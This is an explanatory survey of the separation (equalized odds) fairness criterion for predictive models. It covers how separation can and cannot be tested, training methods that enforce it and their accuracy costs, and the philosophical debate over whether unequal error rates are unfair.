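An estimate from a sample is rarely exactly zero, so the auditor also needs to know whether chance could explain it. No test can settle this in general. Shah and Peters proved that if a test has a guaranteed limit on its false alarm rate, it can't detect any violation at a rate above that limit. Their proof uses the fact that a continuous outcome can encode extra information in its digits. They take any distribution that violates separation and write each person's rounded prediction into the distant digits of their outcome. The new outcome reveals the rounded prediction, so separation holds, but the data are almost identical. A test that rejected separation more than 5 per cent of the time before the change therefore still does so afterwards, when every rejection is a false alarm.

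The full proof adds a little noise and deals with tests that react to tiny changes in the data. The theorem holds at every sample size, even if all the variables are bounded.

Shah and Peters show that some undetectable violations are far from every distribution that satisfies separation. For each such distribution, the probability of some event differs by about 1/24 or more. Independence, by contrast, is testable. An auditor can shuffle the attribute among all the people in the data, see how strong an association chance produces, and limit false alarms without further assumptions. To test separation the same way, the auditor would have to shuffle the attribute among people with the same outcome, and when outcomes are exact repayment amounts, there may be only one person with each.

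The theorem also means that any lower bound an auditor calculates for the conditional mutual information has to rest on assumptions about the distribution. If the bound were valid for every distribution, checking whether it was above zero would itself be a test of separation.

### Testing with a synthetic attribute

Shah and Peters note that the problem becomes testable if one of the conditional distributions is known. Romano and colleagues use the distribution of A given Y. Their test takes a fixed prediction rule and data that played no part in training it:

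1. Split the data into two parts. On the first part, fit a model that predicts R from A and Y.
2. On the second part, calculate the model's mean squared error, t*.
3. Give each person in the second part a synthetic attribute, drawn at random from the distribution of A given that person's Y. If 30 per cent of those who repay 7,000 dollars belong to group 1, each of them receives group 1 with probability 0.3, whatever the bank forecast for them.
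4. Calculate the model's error again, using the synthetic attributes in place of the real ones.
5. Repeat the last two steps K times, and count the synthetic errors that are no larger than t*. The p-value is (1 + this count)/(K + 1).

The synthetic attribute satisfies separation by construction, because it is drawn without using R. If the real attribute also satisfies separation, the real and synthetic data have the same distribution, and t* is equally likely to have any rank among the synthetic errors. If the real attribute helps to predict R, t* will be unusually small. With 999 repetitions, the smallest possible p-value is 0.001, which occurs when every synthetic error is larger than t*.

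The guarantee on false alarms assumes that the cases are independent draws from one population and that the synthetic attributes come from the true distribution of A given Y. Romano and colleagues estimate that distribution from the data. For two groups, they estimate how outcomes are distributed in each group and apply Bayes' rule. For a continuous attribute, they suggest quantile regression. Shah and Peters' theorem still applies, since a misleading estimate of this distribution can push the false alarm rate above the test's stated rate. An older approach fits a linear model of R on Y and A, but Romano and colleagues object that it can also exceed its stated rate when R is not linear in Y.

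In the first simulation, 90 per cent of people belonged to one group, and a different feature mattered in each group. An ordinary linear regression had a typical error of 1.79 in the majority and 5.48 in the minority, and the test gave a p-value of 0.001. For a regression trained towards separation, the p-value was 0.476. In another simulation, which used 2,000 cases to fit the test's model and 2,000 to run the test, ordinary neural networks again had p-values of 0.001, compared with 0.402 and 0.629 for those trained towards separation.

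Romano and colleagues also tested models of medical usage for 15,656 people and of crime in 1,994 communities, over 20 random splits of each data set. Ordinary models had small p-values. For models trained towards separation, the p-values were spread between 0 and 1, as they would be if separation held. But each test had only a fifth of the data, about 400 communities for crime, and a small sample can produce large p-values even when separation is violated.

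Using squared error also limits the test to detecting violations of conditional-mean separation. Suppose the groups' predictions have the same average at every outcome but different spreads. The best model of R in step 1 then doesn't depend on A, so replacing the real attributes with synthetic ones doesn't change its error. The guarantee holds for any statistic, however, so an auditor worried about spread could have the model predict the squared error (R − Y)² instead of R.

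### Testing the covariance of residuals

Shah and Peters propose a test that doesn't require the whole distribution of A given Y. Their *generalised covariance measure* requires only reasonable estimates of two averages. The auditor fits a curve f(Y) that predicts R and a curve g(Y) that predicts A, and multiplies the residuals for each person:

Pᵢ = [Rᵢ − f(Yᵢ)] · [Aᵢ − g(Yᵢ)].

The test statistic is

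T = √n · (mean of Pᵢ) / (standard deviation of Pᵢ).

In large samples T approximately follows a standard Gaussian distribution if separation holds, so the auditor rejects separation at the 5 per cent level when T is above 1.96 or below −1.96. This approximation mainly requires the product of the two curves' mean squared errors to shrink faster than 1/n. This holds if each error shrinks faster than 1/√n, which many standard regression methods achieve when the true curves are reasonably smooth.

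The measure tests a consequence of conditional-mean separation, which requires the average of R − E(R | Y) to be zero for every combination of Y and A. The average is still zero after multiplying R − E(R | Y) by A − E(A | Y), because that factor depends only on Y and A. For two groups, the quantity being tested is a weighted average of the differences between their average predictions at each outcome, so positive and negative differences can cancel. They cancel exactly in the earlier example, where the bank approved repayers at a higher rate in group 1 but defaulters at a higher rate in group 2. The test would generally miss that violation however large the sample.

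Dividing by the standard deviation of the products is important. Shah and Peters show that common tests of partial correlation can raise too many false alarms when forecasts and ages both vary more at some outcomes than at others, even if the straight lines fit perfectly. Testing whether the residuals are fully independent would also fail in that case, because large residuals in R and in A would tend to occur at the same outcomes.

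An auditor can look for more kinds of violation by applying the test to several functions of the prediction, such as approval at ten different cut-offs, and using the largest result. Shah and Peters show how to calculate the threshold for this maximum, provided the auditor chooses the functions without looking at the data.

### What a passed test means

Suppose the groups are equally common at every outcome, and the bank approves about half of the applicants at each outcome, with an approval rate 4 percentage points higher in group 1. The average of the products is then 0.01, and their standard deviation is about 0.25. If a sample shows exactly these values, T is 1.3 with 1,000 applicants, so the bank passes the audit, and 2.8 with 5,000 applicants, so it fails.

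A confidence interval is therefore more informative than a pass. With 1,000 applicants, the 95 per cent interval for the difference in approval rates runs from about −2 to 10 percentage points. The auditor can say that an average difference of 20 points is implausible, but not that there is no difference. This conclusion applies only to the weighted average at one cut-off and relies on well-estimated curves. Romano and colleagues similarly note that their own test can detect some violations but not necessarily all, and that they know of no way to certify that a regression satisfies separation exactly or to bound the violation precisely.

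A pass means even less if the developer used the same test to choose the model. Romano and colleagues used the whole data set to select their training settings, partly by whether the resulting models passed, and then reported results on new random splits of the same data. They acknowledge that these results are still somewhat optimistic. An auditor can avoid this problem by testing the final model on data the developer has never used.

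## How are models trained for separation, and what does it cost?

A developer whose model violates separation can correct its predictions after training, penalise violations during training, or reweight the data beforehand. Correcting predictions is the oldest and simplest method, and it is sometimes optimal for yes-or-no outcomes. But it can also destroy the model's accuracy, even when another model could be both fair and accurate.

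### Correcting predictions after training

Hardt and colleagues proposed the criterion and a correction in the same paper. The correction uses only the prediction R and the group A, and adjusts the decisions in each group, partly at random, until the groups' error rates match.

Suppose two groups are the same size and half the people in each repay their loans. A bank's decisions have a true positive rate of 0.8 and a false positive rate of 0.2 in group 1, and rates of 0.9 and 0.1 in group 2. Without more information about group 1, the bank can't reduce both kinds of error there, so it equalizes the rates by adding errors in group 2. If it reverses a random 12.5 per cent of its decisions in group 2, the true positive rate there falls to 0.875 × 0.9 + 0.125 × 0.1 = 0.8 and the false positive rate rises to 0.875 × 0.1 + 0.125 × 0.9 = 0.2. Equalized odds now holds, but the overall error rate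 has risen from 15 to 20 per cent.

A score gives the bank more options. Each cut-off corresponds to a point on the group's ROC curve, and choosing at random between two cut-offs gives the points on the line joining their two points. The correction uses the pair of error rates that produces the fewest mistakes among those both groups can reach. This usually requires a different cut-off in each group, and may also require randomising between cut-offs in one group.

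Hardt and colleagues proved that if the outcome is binary and the score is the true probability that Y = 1 given X and A, no prediction that satisfies equalized odds makes fewer mistakes than the corrected one. Woodworth and colleagues showed that the correction can fail badly otherwise. In their example, half of all applicants repay. The feature X equals the outcome 80 per cent of the time, A equals it 90 per cent of the time, and X and A are independent given the outcome.

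| Feature X | Group A | Probability of repayment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 97% |
| 0 | 1 | 69% |
| 1 | 0 | 31% |
| 0 | 0 | 3% |

To make as few mistakes as possible, the bank approves everyone in group 1 and nobody in group 0, and is wrong 10 per cent of the time. Because this decision is a copy of A, the correction can't tell applicants in the same group apart. It can equalize the error rates only by approving the same share of repayers and defaulters in both groups, which raises the overall error rate to 50 per cent. If the bank instead approved everyone with X = 1, it would satisfy equalized odds and be wrong only 20 per cent of the time.

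The bank lost the information it needed when it turned probabilities into decisions. If it had kept the probabilities, it could have approved exactly the applicants with X = 1 by using cut-offs of 80 per cent in group 1 and 20 per cent in group 0.

In practice nobody knows the true probabilities, and developers restrict their models to avoid overfitting. Woodworth and colleagues show that this restriction can cause the same failure even when the model predicts a number. Suppose a linear regression may use only one input. The best fit uses A, which is slightly more informative than X. The correction then again leaves only a constant, with a squared error of 0.25. A regression on X alone would have satisfied separation with an error of 0.16.

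If neither error rate of the original decisions differs between groups by more than α, correction raises the overall error rate by at most α. Woodworth and colleagues therefore recommend training a classifier on half the data while keeping the measured violation small, then correcting it on the other half. The second step matters because a complex model can satisfy the constraint on its training data and violate it on new data. After the correction, the guaranteed limit on the violation no longer depends on the model's complexity, only on how many people in the data belong to the rarest combination of group and outcome.

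### Why the first step is hard

The first of these steps can take an impractical amount of computation. Woodworth and colleagues consider linear scores whose sign determines the decision, and measure errors by the hinge loss, a standard substitute for counting mistakes. Let L* be the lowest hinge loss among linear scores whose decisions satisfy equalized odds. Assuming that certain random logical formulas are hard to refute, Woodworth and colleagues prove that finding any function with a loss within 1/8 of L*, and error rates that differ between groups by less than 1/8, takes exponential time in the worst case.

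The proof starts from a known hard problem, in which some linear rule classifies the data well but finding any rule better than guessing takes exponential time. It uses these data as group 1 and adds a second group containing only two kinds of people. It sets their frequencies so that an accurate classifier can satisfy equalized odds only if it is also accurate in group 1. A fast way to train fair classifiers would therefore solve the hard problem.

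This applies to the worst case, and ordinary loan data may be much easier. But it explains why researchers settle for weaker conditions or for penalties without guarantees. One weaker condition is equalized correlations. For linear predictions under squared error, correcting the predictions after training to meet this condition does as well as imposing it from the start.

### Penalising violations during training

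The synthetic attributes that Romano and colleagues use to test for separation can also guide training. If Ã is a person's synthetic attribute, the model minimises

(1 − λ) · (average prediction error) + λ · D[(R, A, Y), (R, Ã, Y)],

where D measures how much the real and synthetic data differ, and λ, between 0 and 1, sets the weight on fairness. If the two sets of data have the same distribution, separation holds exactly, and the converse is also true.

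To calculate D, Romano and colleagues train a second neural network to distinguish real from synthetic data. They alternate between training this network and training the first to predict Y while making the real and synthetic data harder to distinguish. Because this kind of training is often unstable, they add a penalty on the difference between R's covariance with A and its covariance with Ã.

They first tried the method on the simulation described earlier, where an ordinary linear regression was much less accurate for the minority. With the penalty, the typical error fell from about 5 to 3.07 in the minority but rose from 1.79 to 3.35 in the majority. The overall typical error rose from 2.29 to 3.33, so the squared error more than doubled.

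In this simulation we can calculate how much of that loss of accuracy is necessary. The outcome is three times the first feature in the majority and three times the second in the minority, plus noise with a standard deviation of 1. A linear prediction that uses the same weights for everyone satisfies separation only if it weights the two features equally. The best such prediction is 2.7 times their sum, with a typical error of 3.02 in both groups, so the trained model came fairly close. But a regression with separate weights for each group would also satisfy separation, with a typical error of only 1 in both groups, so the large error comes from combining separation with shared weights.

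On the medical and crime data described earlier, Romano and colleagues treated race as a binary attribute and did not give it to the models as an input. They compared their method with the maximal correlation penalty of Mary and colleagues and with adversarial debiasing, a 2018 method that trains a second network to predict the attribute from the model's prediction and the outcome. All three methods produced models that mostly passed the test for separation. These models had slightly higher errors than ordinary models, and the new method did slightly better than the other two. The loss of accuracy was considerably larger on a third data set, which contains about 13,000 nursery school applications ranked in four classes.

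These comparisons show whether each model passed a test, but not how large its remaining violation was. A reviewer of Romano and colleagues' paper criticised this and asked for curves of how error and violation change together as the penalty grows. Without them, a reader can't tell whether one method is better or is merely at a different point on the same curve.

Romano and colleagues also suggest reporting a set of likely outcomes for each person instead of a single prediction. They calibrate the sets separately in each group, so that in every group at least 90 per cent of them contain the true outcome. This holds for any model and any sample size if the cases are independent draws from one population. It doesn't imply separation, but decision makers can see when predictions are less precise for one group, because that group's sets are larger.

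### Several attributes at once

To draw the synthetic attributes, a developer has to estimate the distribution of A given Y. This is manageable for one attribute but difficult for ten, especially if some are categorical and others continuous. *Flexible Fairness Learning via Inverse Conditional Permutation* (Lai and Guan, 2024) avoids the problem by shuffling people's real attributes instead of generating new ones. Each person's attributes stay together as a set, so combinations such as race and age remain realistic.

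A uniform shuffle would destroy the relation between A and Y, which separation allows. The method, called FairICP, therefore favours shuffles that fit the outcomes. The probability of a shuffle is proportional to the product, over all people, of

q(outcome of the person | attributes assigned to the person),

where q is an estimate of how outcomes depend on attributes. Suppose a borrower from group 1 repaid 8,000 dollars and one from group 2 repaid 2,000. Let the probability of repaying 8,000 be 0.4 in group 1 and 0.1 in group 2, and the probability of repaying 2,000 be 0.1 in group 1 and 0.4 in group 2. The product is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 if the two keep their attributes and 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 if they swap. They therefore swap with probability 0.01/0.17, or about 6 per cent. If both had repaid the same sum, they would swap half the time.

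By Bayes' rule, these probabilities are the same as those based on the distribution of A given Y, because the other factors cancel when the same attributes and outcomes are only rearranged. The developer therefore only has to model one outcome from many attributes, which is an ordinary prediction problem, but the guarantee is slightly weaker. If the real and shuffled data have the same distribution, Lai and Guan prove that separation holds given the whole set of attributes in the sample, and that this conditional form approaches ordinary separation as the sample grows.

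Simulations with 500 training cases and up to about ten attributes compared FairICP with the method of Romano and colleagues. They measured violations with a coefficient that runs from 0 to 1 and is 0 exactly when separation holds. FairICP's advantage grew with the number of attributes and was largest when only one attribute affected the outcome and the rest were noise. FairICP also performed almost as well as a version that knew the true distribution of Y given A.

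On the crime data, Lai and Guan treated the percentages of African American, Hispanic and Asian residents as three continuous protected attributes. Over 100 random splits, FairICP achieved a better trade-off between error and violation than either Romano and colleagues' method or the maximal correlation penalty, especially with all three attributes. That penalty handles only one attribute at a time, so Lai and Guan averaged it over the three, which doesn't penalize dependence on combinations of them. On COMPAS data, with race and sex as the protected attributes, FairICP did about as well as a method designed for yes-or-no outcomes and categorical attributes.

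Lai and Guan also prove that if their training reaches its theoretical optimum, the prediction is both fair and as accurate as possible. But this optimum exists only when the most accurate prediction already satisfies separation. It doesn't in the Gaussian loan model, so the developer has to compromise between fairness and accuracy.

### Aligning internal representations

A developer can intervene in the internal representation from which the model computes its prediction, instead of penalising the prediction itself. The usual aim is to remove information about the group, so that the representation has the same distribution in every group. *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, published in September 2026, shows that this can worsen violations of separation. The paper distinguishes this overall alignment from alignment within each outcome, which requires the distribution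 to match across groups only among people with the same Y.

Overall alignment produces independence, which conflicts with separation when base rates differ. In the loan table at the start, 80 of 100 applicants repay in group 1 and 40 of 100 in group 2. If the bank must approve 50 from each group and chooses as well as possible, it approves 50 of the 80 repayers in group 1, and all 40 repayers plus 10 defaulters in group 2. The true positive rates are then 62.5 and 100 per cent, so separation fails. Under independence, the two groups' error rates must add up to at least the difference in their base rates, here 40 percentage points, even with perfect information about the applicants.

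*Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* tests both forms of alignment on five data sets of personal or community records and two chest X-ray tasks. To make the base rates differ more, the researchers removed half the positive cases from one group, usually the one with the lower base rate. The table shows the gap in equalized odds, with the AUROC in brackets. The AUROC is the probability that the model scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5.

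| Data | No alignment | Overall alignment | Alignment within outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | 0.28 (0.89) | 0.40 (0.79) | 0.08 (0.86) |
| Dutch census | 0.05 (0.90) | 0.31 (0.71) | 0.03 (0.89) |
| Crime in communities | 0.20 (0.85) | 0.28 (0.67) | 0.28 (0.85) |
| Taiwan credit | 0.08 (0.75) | 0.14 (0.68) | 0.01 (0.75) |
| COMPAS | 0.15 (0.71) | 0.11 (0.64) | 0.04 (0.69) |
| X-ray, edema | 0.10 (0.84) | 0.05 (0.83) | 0.02 (0.83) |
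| X-ray, enlarged heart | 0.09 (0.85) | 0.05 (0.84) | 0.01 (0.84) |

Overall alignment widened the gap in four of the seven cases and sharply reduced accuracy on all five sets of records. Alignment within outcomes narrowed the gap in six cases and lowered AUROC by at most 0.03. The exception was the crime data, where one group had fewer than 80 communities with one of the outcomes.

The new bias therefore comes from removing too much information about the group. Removing only the group information that the outcome doesn't explain usually helps, but no method removed all of it, and separate classifiers could still guess the group from the aligned representations better than chance. Overall alignment narrowed the gap in some tasks, including the X-ray tasks, where the original models had encoded the patient's sex very strongly. This excess information may have mattered more than the remaining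 differences in base rates.

Alignment within outcomes can also hide medically important differences. If the patients with a disease are more severely ill in one group, according to the paper, the method has to give patients of different severity the same representation. Alignment also worsens calibration. On the Adult data, the gap between the groups in how far average predictions missed average outcomes rose from 0.02 to 0.15. The experiments cover only classification, so they don't show how well alignment works for continuous outcomes.

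### Reweighting the data before training

Xi and Yu's *FairReweighing* changes the data instead of the model. It gives each person a weight that depends on their attribute and outcome:

W(a, y) = p(a) · p(y) / p(a, y).

Combinations of A and Y get more weight when they are rarer than they would be if A and Y were independent. These are the weights for the loan table.

| Group | Outcome | People | Weight | Weighted number |
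|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Repaid | 80 | 0.75 | 60 |
| 1 | Defaulted | 20 | 2 | 40 |
| 2 | Repaid | 40 | 1.5 | 60 |
| 2 | Defaulted | 60 | 0.67 | 40 |

In the weighted data, both groups have a repayment rate of 60 per cent, so group membership alone no longer helps predict repayment. For continuous variables, the method estimates the densities by counting the cases within a fixed distance or by smoothing the data with bell curves. The developer can then train any model that accepts weights.

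Xi and Yu prove that the trained model satisfies separation on its training data if the features are independent of A given Y:

1. Multiplying the density p(x, a, y) by the weight gives p(a) · p(y) · p(x | a, y).
2. By the assumption, p(x | a, y) equals p(x | y), so the weighted density is p(a) · p(x, y).
3. In the weighted data A is therefore independent of X and Y together. A model that learns this distribution exactly has no use for A and predicts from X alone.
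4. By the assumption again, any prediction from X alone is independent of A given Y.

Under this assumption, the weighted data have the same joint distribution of X and Y as the original data, so the developer would get the same model by deleting A and training without weights. The assumption is unrealistic for most regression problems. It holds under label shift, where the outcome causes the features in the same way in every group, but not for a credit rating that comes before repayment.

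However, the method can work when the assumption fails. In the Gaussian loan model with equal variances, the weights give the outcome the same distribution in both groups. A linear regression of the weighted outcomes on X and A then gives 0.4 + 1.2X − 0.6μ_A, the most accurate linear prediction that satisfies separation. The weights help here because the model uses A to offset the difference in ratings, so deleting A would not achieve separation. If one group's ratings vary more than the other's, this offset no longer achieves separation.

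Xi and Yu tested the method with linear regression and averaged the results over 20 random splits. They compared it with three earlier fair regression methods, by Berk, Agarwal, Narasimhan and their colleagues. On law school data, they predicted the first-year grades of 22,407 students, with race as the attribute. On the crime data, the attribute was whether the community was mainly white. The table gives the average density ratio, which is 1 under separation.

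| Data | Training | Density ratio | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law school | Ordinary | 1.240 | 0.073 |
| Law school | Three earlier methods | 1.096 to 1.113 | 0.073 to 0.075 |
| Law school | FairReweighing | 1.032 | 0.074 |
| Crime | Ordinary | 1.579 | 0.020 |
| Crime | Three earlier methods | 1.130 to 1.166 | 0.024 to 0.029 |
| Crime | FairReweighing | 1.099 | 0.024 |

These figures are for the version that counts neighbouring cases. The version with bell curves reached similar ratios, with an error of 0.079 on the law school data and 0.023 on the crime data. The improvement barely increased the squared error on the law school data but increased it by a fifth on the crime data, the same proportion as in the Gaussian loan model.

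The comparison favors the new method because the three earlier ones were designed for goals other than separation: similar treatment of similar individuals, independence, and fairness in ranking pairs of people. Xi and Yu acknowledge this, but they wrongly explain it by calling their method the first designed for separation in regression. Romano and colleagues had trained regressions for separation in 2020, on the same crime data, and compared them with the penalty that Mary and colleagues had published in 2019 for continuous outcomes. These results don't show whether reweighting does better than those penalties, although it is simpler to use.

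### Information about the outcome and the group

Xu studies the best trade-off between utility and separation that any model can achieve, whereas a single experiment shows the trade-off for only one model on one data set. The utility u of a prediction R is the mutual information I(R; Y), which measures how much R reveals about the outcome Y. The violation v of separation is the conditional mutual information I(R; A | Y).

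The two add up to the information that R carries about the outcome and the group together:

u + v = I(R; (Y, A)) ≤ I((X, A); Y) + I((X, A); A | Y).

The right-hand side is the most that X and A could reveal. Xu calls it a budget, but it doesn't force a trade-off, since a prediction may leave part of it unused. For Woodworth and colleagues' example, in natural logarithms, the values are:

| Prediction | Utility u | Violation v |
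|---|---|---|
| X | 0.19 | 0 |
| A | 0.37 | 0.33 |
| Probability of repayment, given X and A | 0.44 | 0.33 |

The probability of repayment predicts the outcome better than A does and violates separation by the same amount. A bank that used A alone would lose utility without gaining any fairness.

The *Pareto frontier* is the curve showing the highest utility available at each level of violation. Xu proves that randomising between predictions can improve this frontier. Suppose the bank tosses a coin, uses X for heads and the probability of repayment for tails, and reveals the result of the toss. Because the toss is independent of the applicant, the utility and violation are averages of the two predictions' values: u = (0.19 + 0.44)/2 = 0.32 and v = (0 + 0.33)/2 = 0.16. Changing the coin's bias gives the other points on the line between the two predictions.

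Mixing more than two predictions gains nothing at the frontier. Any randomised prediction is a weighted average of deterministic ones, so its point lies in the smallest convex region that contains theirs, or on its edge. Every point on the upper edge of such a region in the plane lies on a line between two of its corners, or is a corner itself. (If no prediction sits exactly at a corner, some come arbitrarily close.)

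The resulting frontier never curves upward, so each further reduction in the violation lowers utility by at least as much as the previous reduction of the same size. But the violation is low only on average. In the coin example, applicants who get tails still receive a prediction with the full violation of 0.33.

### When a trade-off is unavoidable

Xu proves that under two conditions, a prediction that satisfies separation can't have a higher utility than the best prediction from X alone. The features must be independent of A given Y, and every outcome that occurs must be possible in every group. The argument is short for two groups:

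1. Let R = f(X, A) satisfy separation. Replace A by a fixed group a₀ for everyone, which gives the prediction f(X, a₀).
2. Among people with outcome y in group a₀, the two predictions are identical.
3. Separation means that R has the same distribution at outcome y in every group. The assumption about X means the same for f(X, a₀).
4. The two predictions therefore have the same distribution at every outcome, and the same utility. But f(X, a₀) doesn't use A.

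Any prediction with a higher utility must therefore violate separation. In the example, the limit is 0.19. By the same argument, the lowest error rate that any prediction with equalized odds can achieve is 20 per cent.

The second condition excludes cases such as Y = A, where knowing the group reveals the outcome without violating separation. The first is a strong assumption that Xi and Yu also make. The Gaussian loan model doesn't meet this first condition, and its best linear prediction under separation has to use A. Xu leaves open exactly when a trade-off is unavoidable for general distributions.

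### A penalty for discrete outcomes

The theory covers continuous outcomes and attributes. The training method that Xu derives from it needs both to be discrete, because it estimates the violation by sorting people by outcome and group. For each combination, it averages the probabilities that the model assigns to the possible outcomes. The penalty is

Σ P(y) · Σ P(a | y) · KL(average for group a at outcome y ‖ average for all groups at outcome y),

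summed over groups and then outcomes. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the difference between two distributions that is zero when they are equal. No second network is needed, and Xu rescales the penalty and the prediction error during training so that neither overwhelms the other.

Because the penalty compares averages, it measures separation for decisions sampled from the model's probabilities. For the score itself, it enforces only conditional-mean separation, so a fixed cut-off can still produce unequal error rates. It therefore matters that Xu evaluates random and fixed decisions separately.

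The experiments plot utility against violation of separation on five data sets and compare the penalty with up to six other methods, including that of Romano and colleagues. The loss of utility varied greatly across data sets. On records of a Portuguese bank's marketing campaign, the models could remove most of the violation with little loss of utility, but utility dropped steeply as the violation approached zero. On the Adult and COMPAS data, utility declined gradually. On the Adult data, a model without access to the protected attribute had almost no violation, and other models exceeded its utility only with a positive violation, as the theorem predicts when its conditions hold.

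The new penalty usually gave the steadiest curves. But on the Adult data, FairDRO, which concentrates on the groups with the worst errors, did slightly better for random decisions, and on COMPAS another method did slightly better for fixed ones. On 203,000 celebrity photographs, several methods looked equally fair once a cut-off had turned their scores into decisions, although the scores still differed between groups among people with the same outcome.

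Xu also predicted which of 20 occupations a person has while protecting nine racial groups, a task that methods for yes-or-no outcomes can't handle directly. The penalty again gave a smooth curve and kept accuracy competitive at low violations. But the main experiment had only 2,576 people for 180 combinations of occupation and race, or about 14 per combination. For fixed decisions, the formula for the upward bias of such estimates gives 20 × 19 × 8 / (2 × 2,576) = 0.59, which is far too large for measuring a small violation. The formula is also unreliable with so few people per combination. A larger version of the data has 576,000 people, which reduces the bias given by the formula to less than 0.003.

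## Is separation a good test of fairness?

Enforcing separation usually makes predictions less accurate, and it can require random decisions or different cut-offs for different groups. Whether these drawbacks are worth accepting depends on whether separation captures something fairness requires. The debate has mostly been about yes-or-no predictions for defendants and borrowers, and some steps in the argument change when the outcome is a quantity.

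### The case for separation

Separation lets predictions differ between groups only to the extent that outcomes differ. A bank that satisfies it can't refuse reliable applicants from one group more often because other members of that group tend to default. Calibration by group allows this. A bank that knows only each applicant's group and predicts that group's repayment rate is calibrated by group, but it treats every reliable applicant in the group with the lower rate as a bad risk.

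Hardt and colleagues also argued that separation rewards accurate prediction and moves the burden of uncertainty from the people judged to the decision maker. In the earlier example of correction after training, a bank was wrong about 20 per cent of group 1 and 10 per cent of group 2, and equalized odds raised group 2's error rate to 20 per cent as well. If better data let the bank judge group 1 as accurately as group 2, the overall error rate would fall from 20 to 10 per cent under equalized odds, but only from 15 to 10 per cent without the constraint. Equalized odds therefore doubles the accuracy the bank gains by collecting data on the group it understands least.

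Until the bank collects the data, however, the correction also harms applicants. It doubles the share of group 2's repayers whom the bank refuses, because the bank knows too little about other people.

Loi, Herlitz and Heidari propose a more general principle: people who are equal in the features that justify unequal outcomes should have the same statistical prospects of benefit or harm, whatever their morally arbitrary traits. A poster on the theory, *Fair equality of chances*, explains that this principle becomes separation if the true outcome is what justifies unequal treatment and the decision is the benefit. If the outcome and the decision swap roles, it becomes sufficiency. The principle therefore gives a reason to accept separation to someone who thinks that repaying is what entitles a person to a loan, but not to someone who thinks loans should go to those who seem likely to repay,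 given the evidence.

### Equal standards, unequal error rates

A decision maker who applies one standard to everyone can still make errors at different rates. Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, imagines a caving trip that is unsafe for anyone over six feet tall. The organiser doesn't know people's heights, so he excludes everyone with a long stride, regardless of sex. Stride matters only as evidence of height, and it is equally good evidence for men and women. Men are taller on average, and in Long's example the organiser wrongly excludes 20 per cent of the women who are short enough to go safely and 50 per cent of the men who are.

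Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, attribute such gaps in error rates to *infra-marginality*. An error rate averages over everyone with a given outcome, including clear cases far from the cut-off, so it depends on how risk is spread within each group. In their view, fairness requires applying the same standard to borderline cases in every group. For example, the least promising woman a college admits should be exactly as promising as the least promising man it admits.

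Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, describes a prediction problem with no social complications. Each person receives a coin labelled with its chance of landing heads, then goes at random to one of two rooms. The predictor uses the number on the label as the person's score and predicts heads if it is above one half. It ignores which room the person is in, and no predictor could do better.

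| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Coins | 12 with chance 0.75, 8 with chance 0.125 | 10 with chance 0.6, 10 with chance 0.4 |
| Coins that land heads | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |
| Average score of heads people | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| Average score of tails people | 0.31 | 0.48 |

Equalized odds fails even though the base rates are equal, so the failure doesn't come from the familiar conflict with calibration, which requires unequal base rates. The average scores given the outcome also differ between the groups, so relaxing separation to conditional means doesn't help. Of the eleven statistical criteria Hedden considers, only calibration by group holds.

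Enforcing equalized odds here would be perverse. Given the labels in room B, no predictor can get its error rate there below 40 per cent, so the predictor would have to be wrong about eight people in room A instead of four. Philosophers call this levelling down, because it makes room A worse off and benefits nobody in room B.

In *People are not coins*, Hertweck (2023) summarises a reply written with three colleagues. The reply argues that separation is a criterion for inferences from other people's data. A court makes such an inference when it infers one defendant's behaviour from the records of others, whereas a coin's label gives that coin's own chance. Fleisher, in *Algorithmic Fairness Criteria as Evidence*, answers by changing the example. The labels now come from the past behaviour of other coins made in the same factory run, and an institution uses the predictions to distribute a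 scarce good that society has decided to hand out by lottery. The error rates are still unequal, and nobody seems to have a complaint.

A more serious limit on the example is that the rooms are small. With twenty people in each, chance can easily put most of the clear cases in one room. With a million in each, random assignment would give both rooms almost the same mix of coins, and the violation would almost disappear. A large violation in a large population therefore means that the groups differ in a way that chance doesn't explain, and the explanation may matter morally. Hedden grants that race, unlike a room, influences people's features and has been a basis of oppression. The example shows that a fair predictor can violate separation, but a violation by a court or a bank may still be informative, and Hedden doesn't claim otherwise.

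The philosopher David Grant defends a revised version of equalized odds that the predictor in the coin example satisfies. It compares people who are qualified at the time of the decision, instead of people whose outcomes later turn out well. If the relevant quality is a disposition, such as a defendant's risk of reoffending, qualification depends on the objective chance, not on what the person later does. Everyone whose coin has a chance of heads above one half then counts as a heads person, however the coin lands. The predictor classifies all forty people correctly, so both rooms have error rates of zero.

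This removes luck from the comparison, but borderline cases still affect it. If the labels were slightly blurred, the predictor would misread a chance of 0.6 as below a half more often than a chance of 0.75, and the rooms would again have different error rates. Borsboom and colleagues' theorem about test scores holds for the same reason. A defender of the revised criterion must either call that difference unfair or compare only people with exactly the same chance.

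### Would anyone have reason to complain?

Long's main argument is about a teacher who grades two sections of a course. The teacher is fallible, and in each section one in five papers that received a B deserved an A.

| Section | Papers that deserve an A | Papers that deserve a B | Bs given | Bs given by mistake | Share of A papers that receive a B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 10 | 10 | 2 | 10% |
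| 2 | 10 | 20 | 20 | 4 | 40% |

Filbert, a student in section 2 whose A paper received a B, complains that the same mistake was a quarter as likely in section 1. Long replies that Filbert has no reason to want to switch sections, because the teacher grades both the same way. If a higher false positive rate gives nobody a reason to prefer being in another group, then nobody has grounds to complain that it makes the procedure unfair, and the inequality alone doesn't make it unfair.

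Miscalibration does give people such a reason. Suppose a risk score of 8 means an 80 per cent chance of rearrest for white defendants and a 60 per cent chance for Black defendants, and a judge detains everyone who scores 8. Then 40 per cent of the Black defendants with that score would not have been rearrested, compared with 20 per cent of the white defendants. A Black defendant with that score would rationally prefer the judge to treat them as white.

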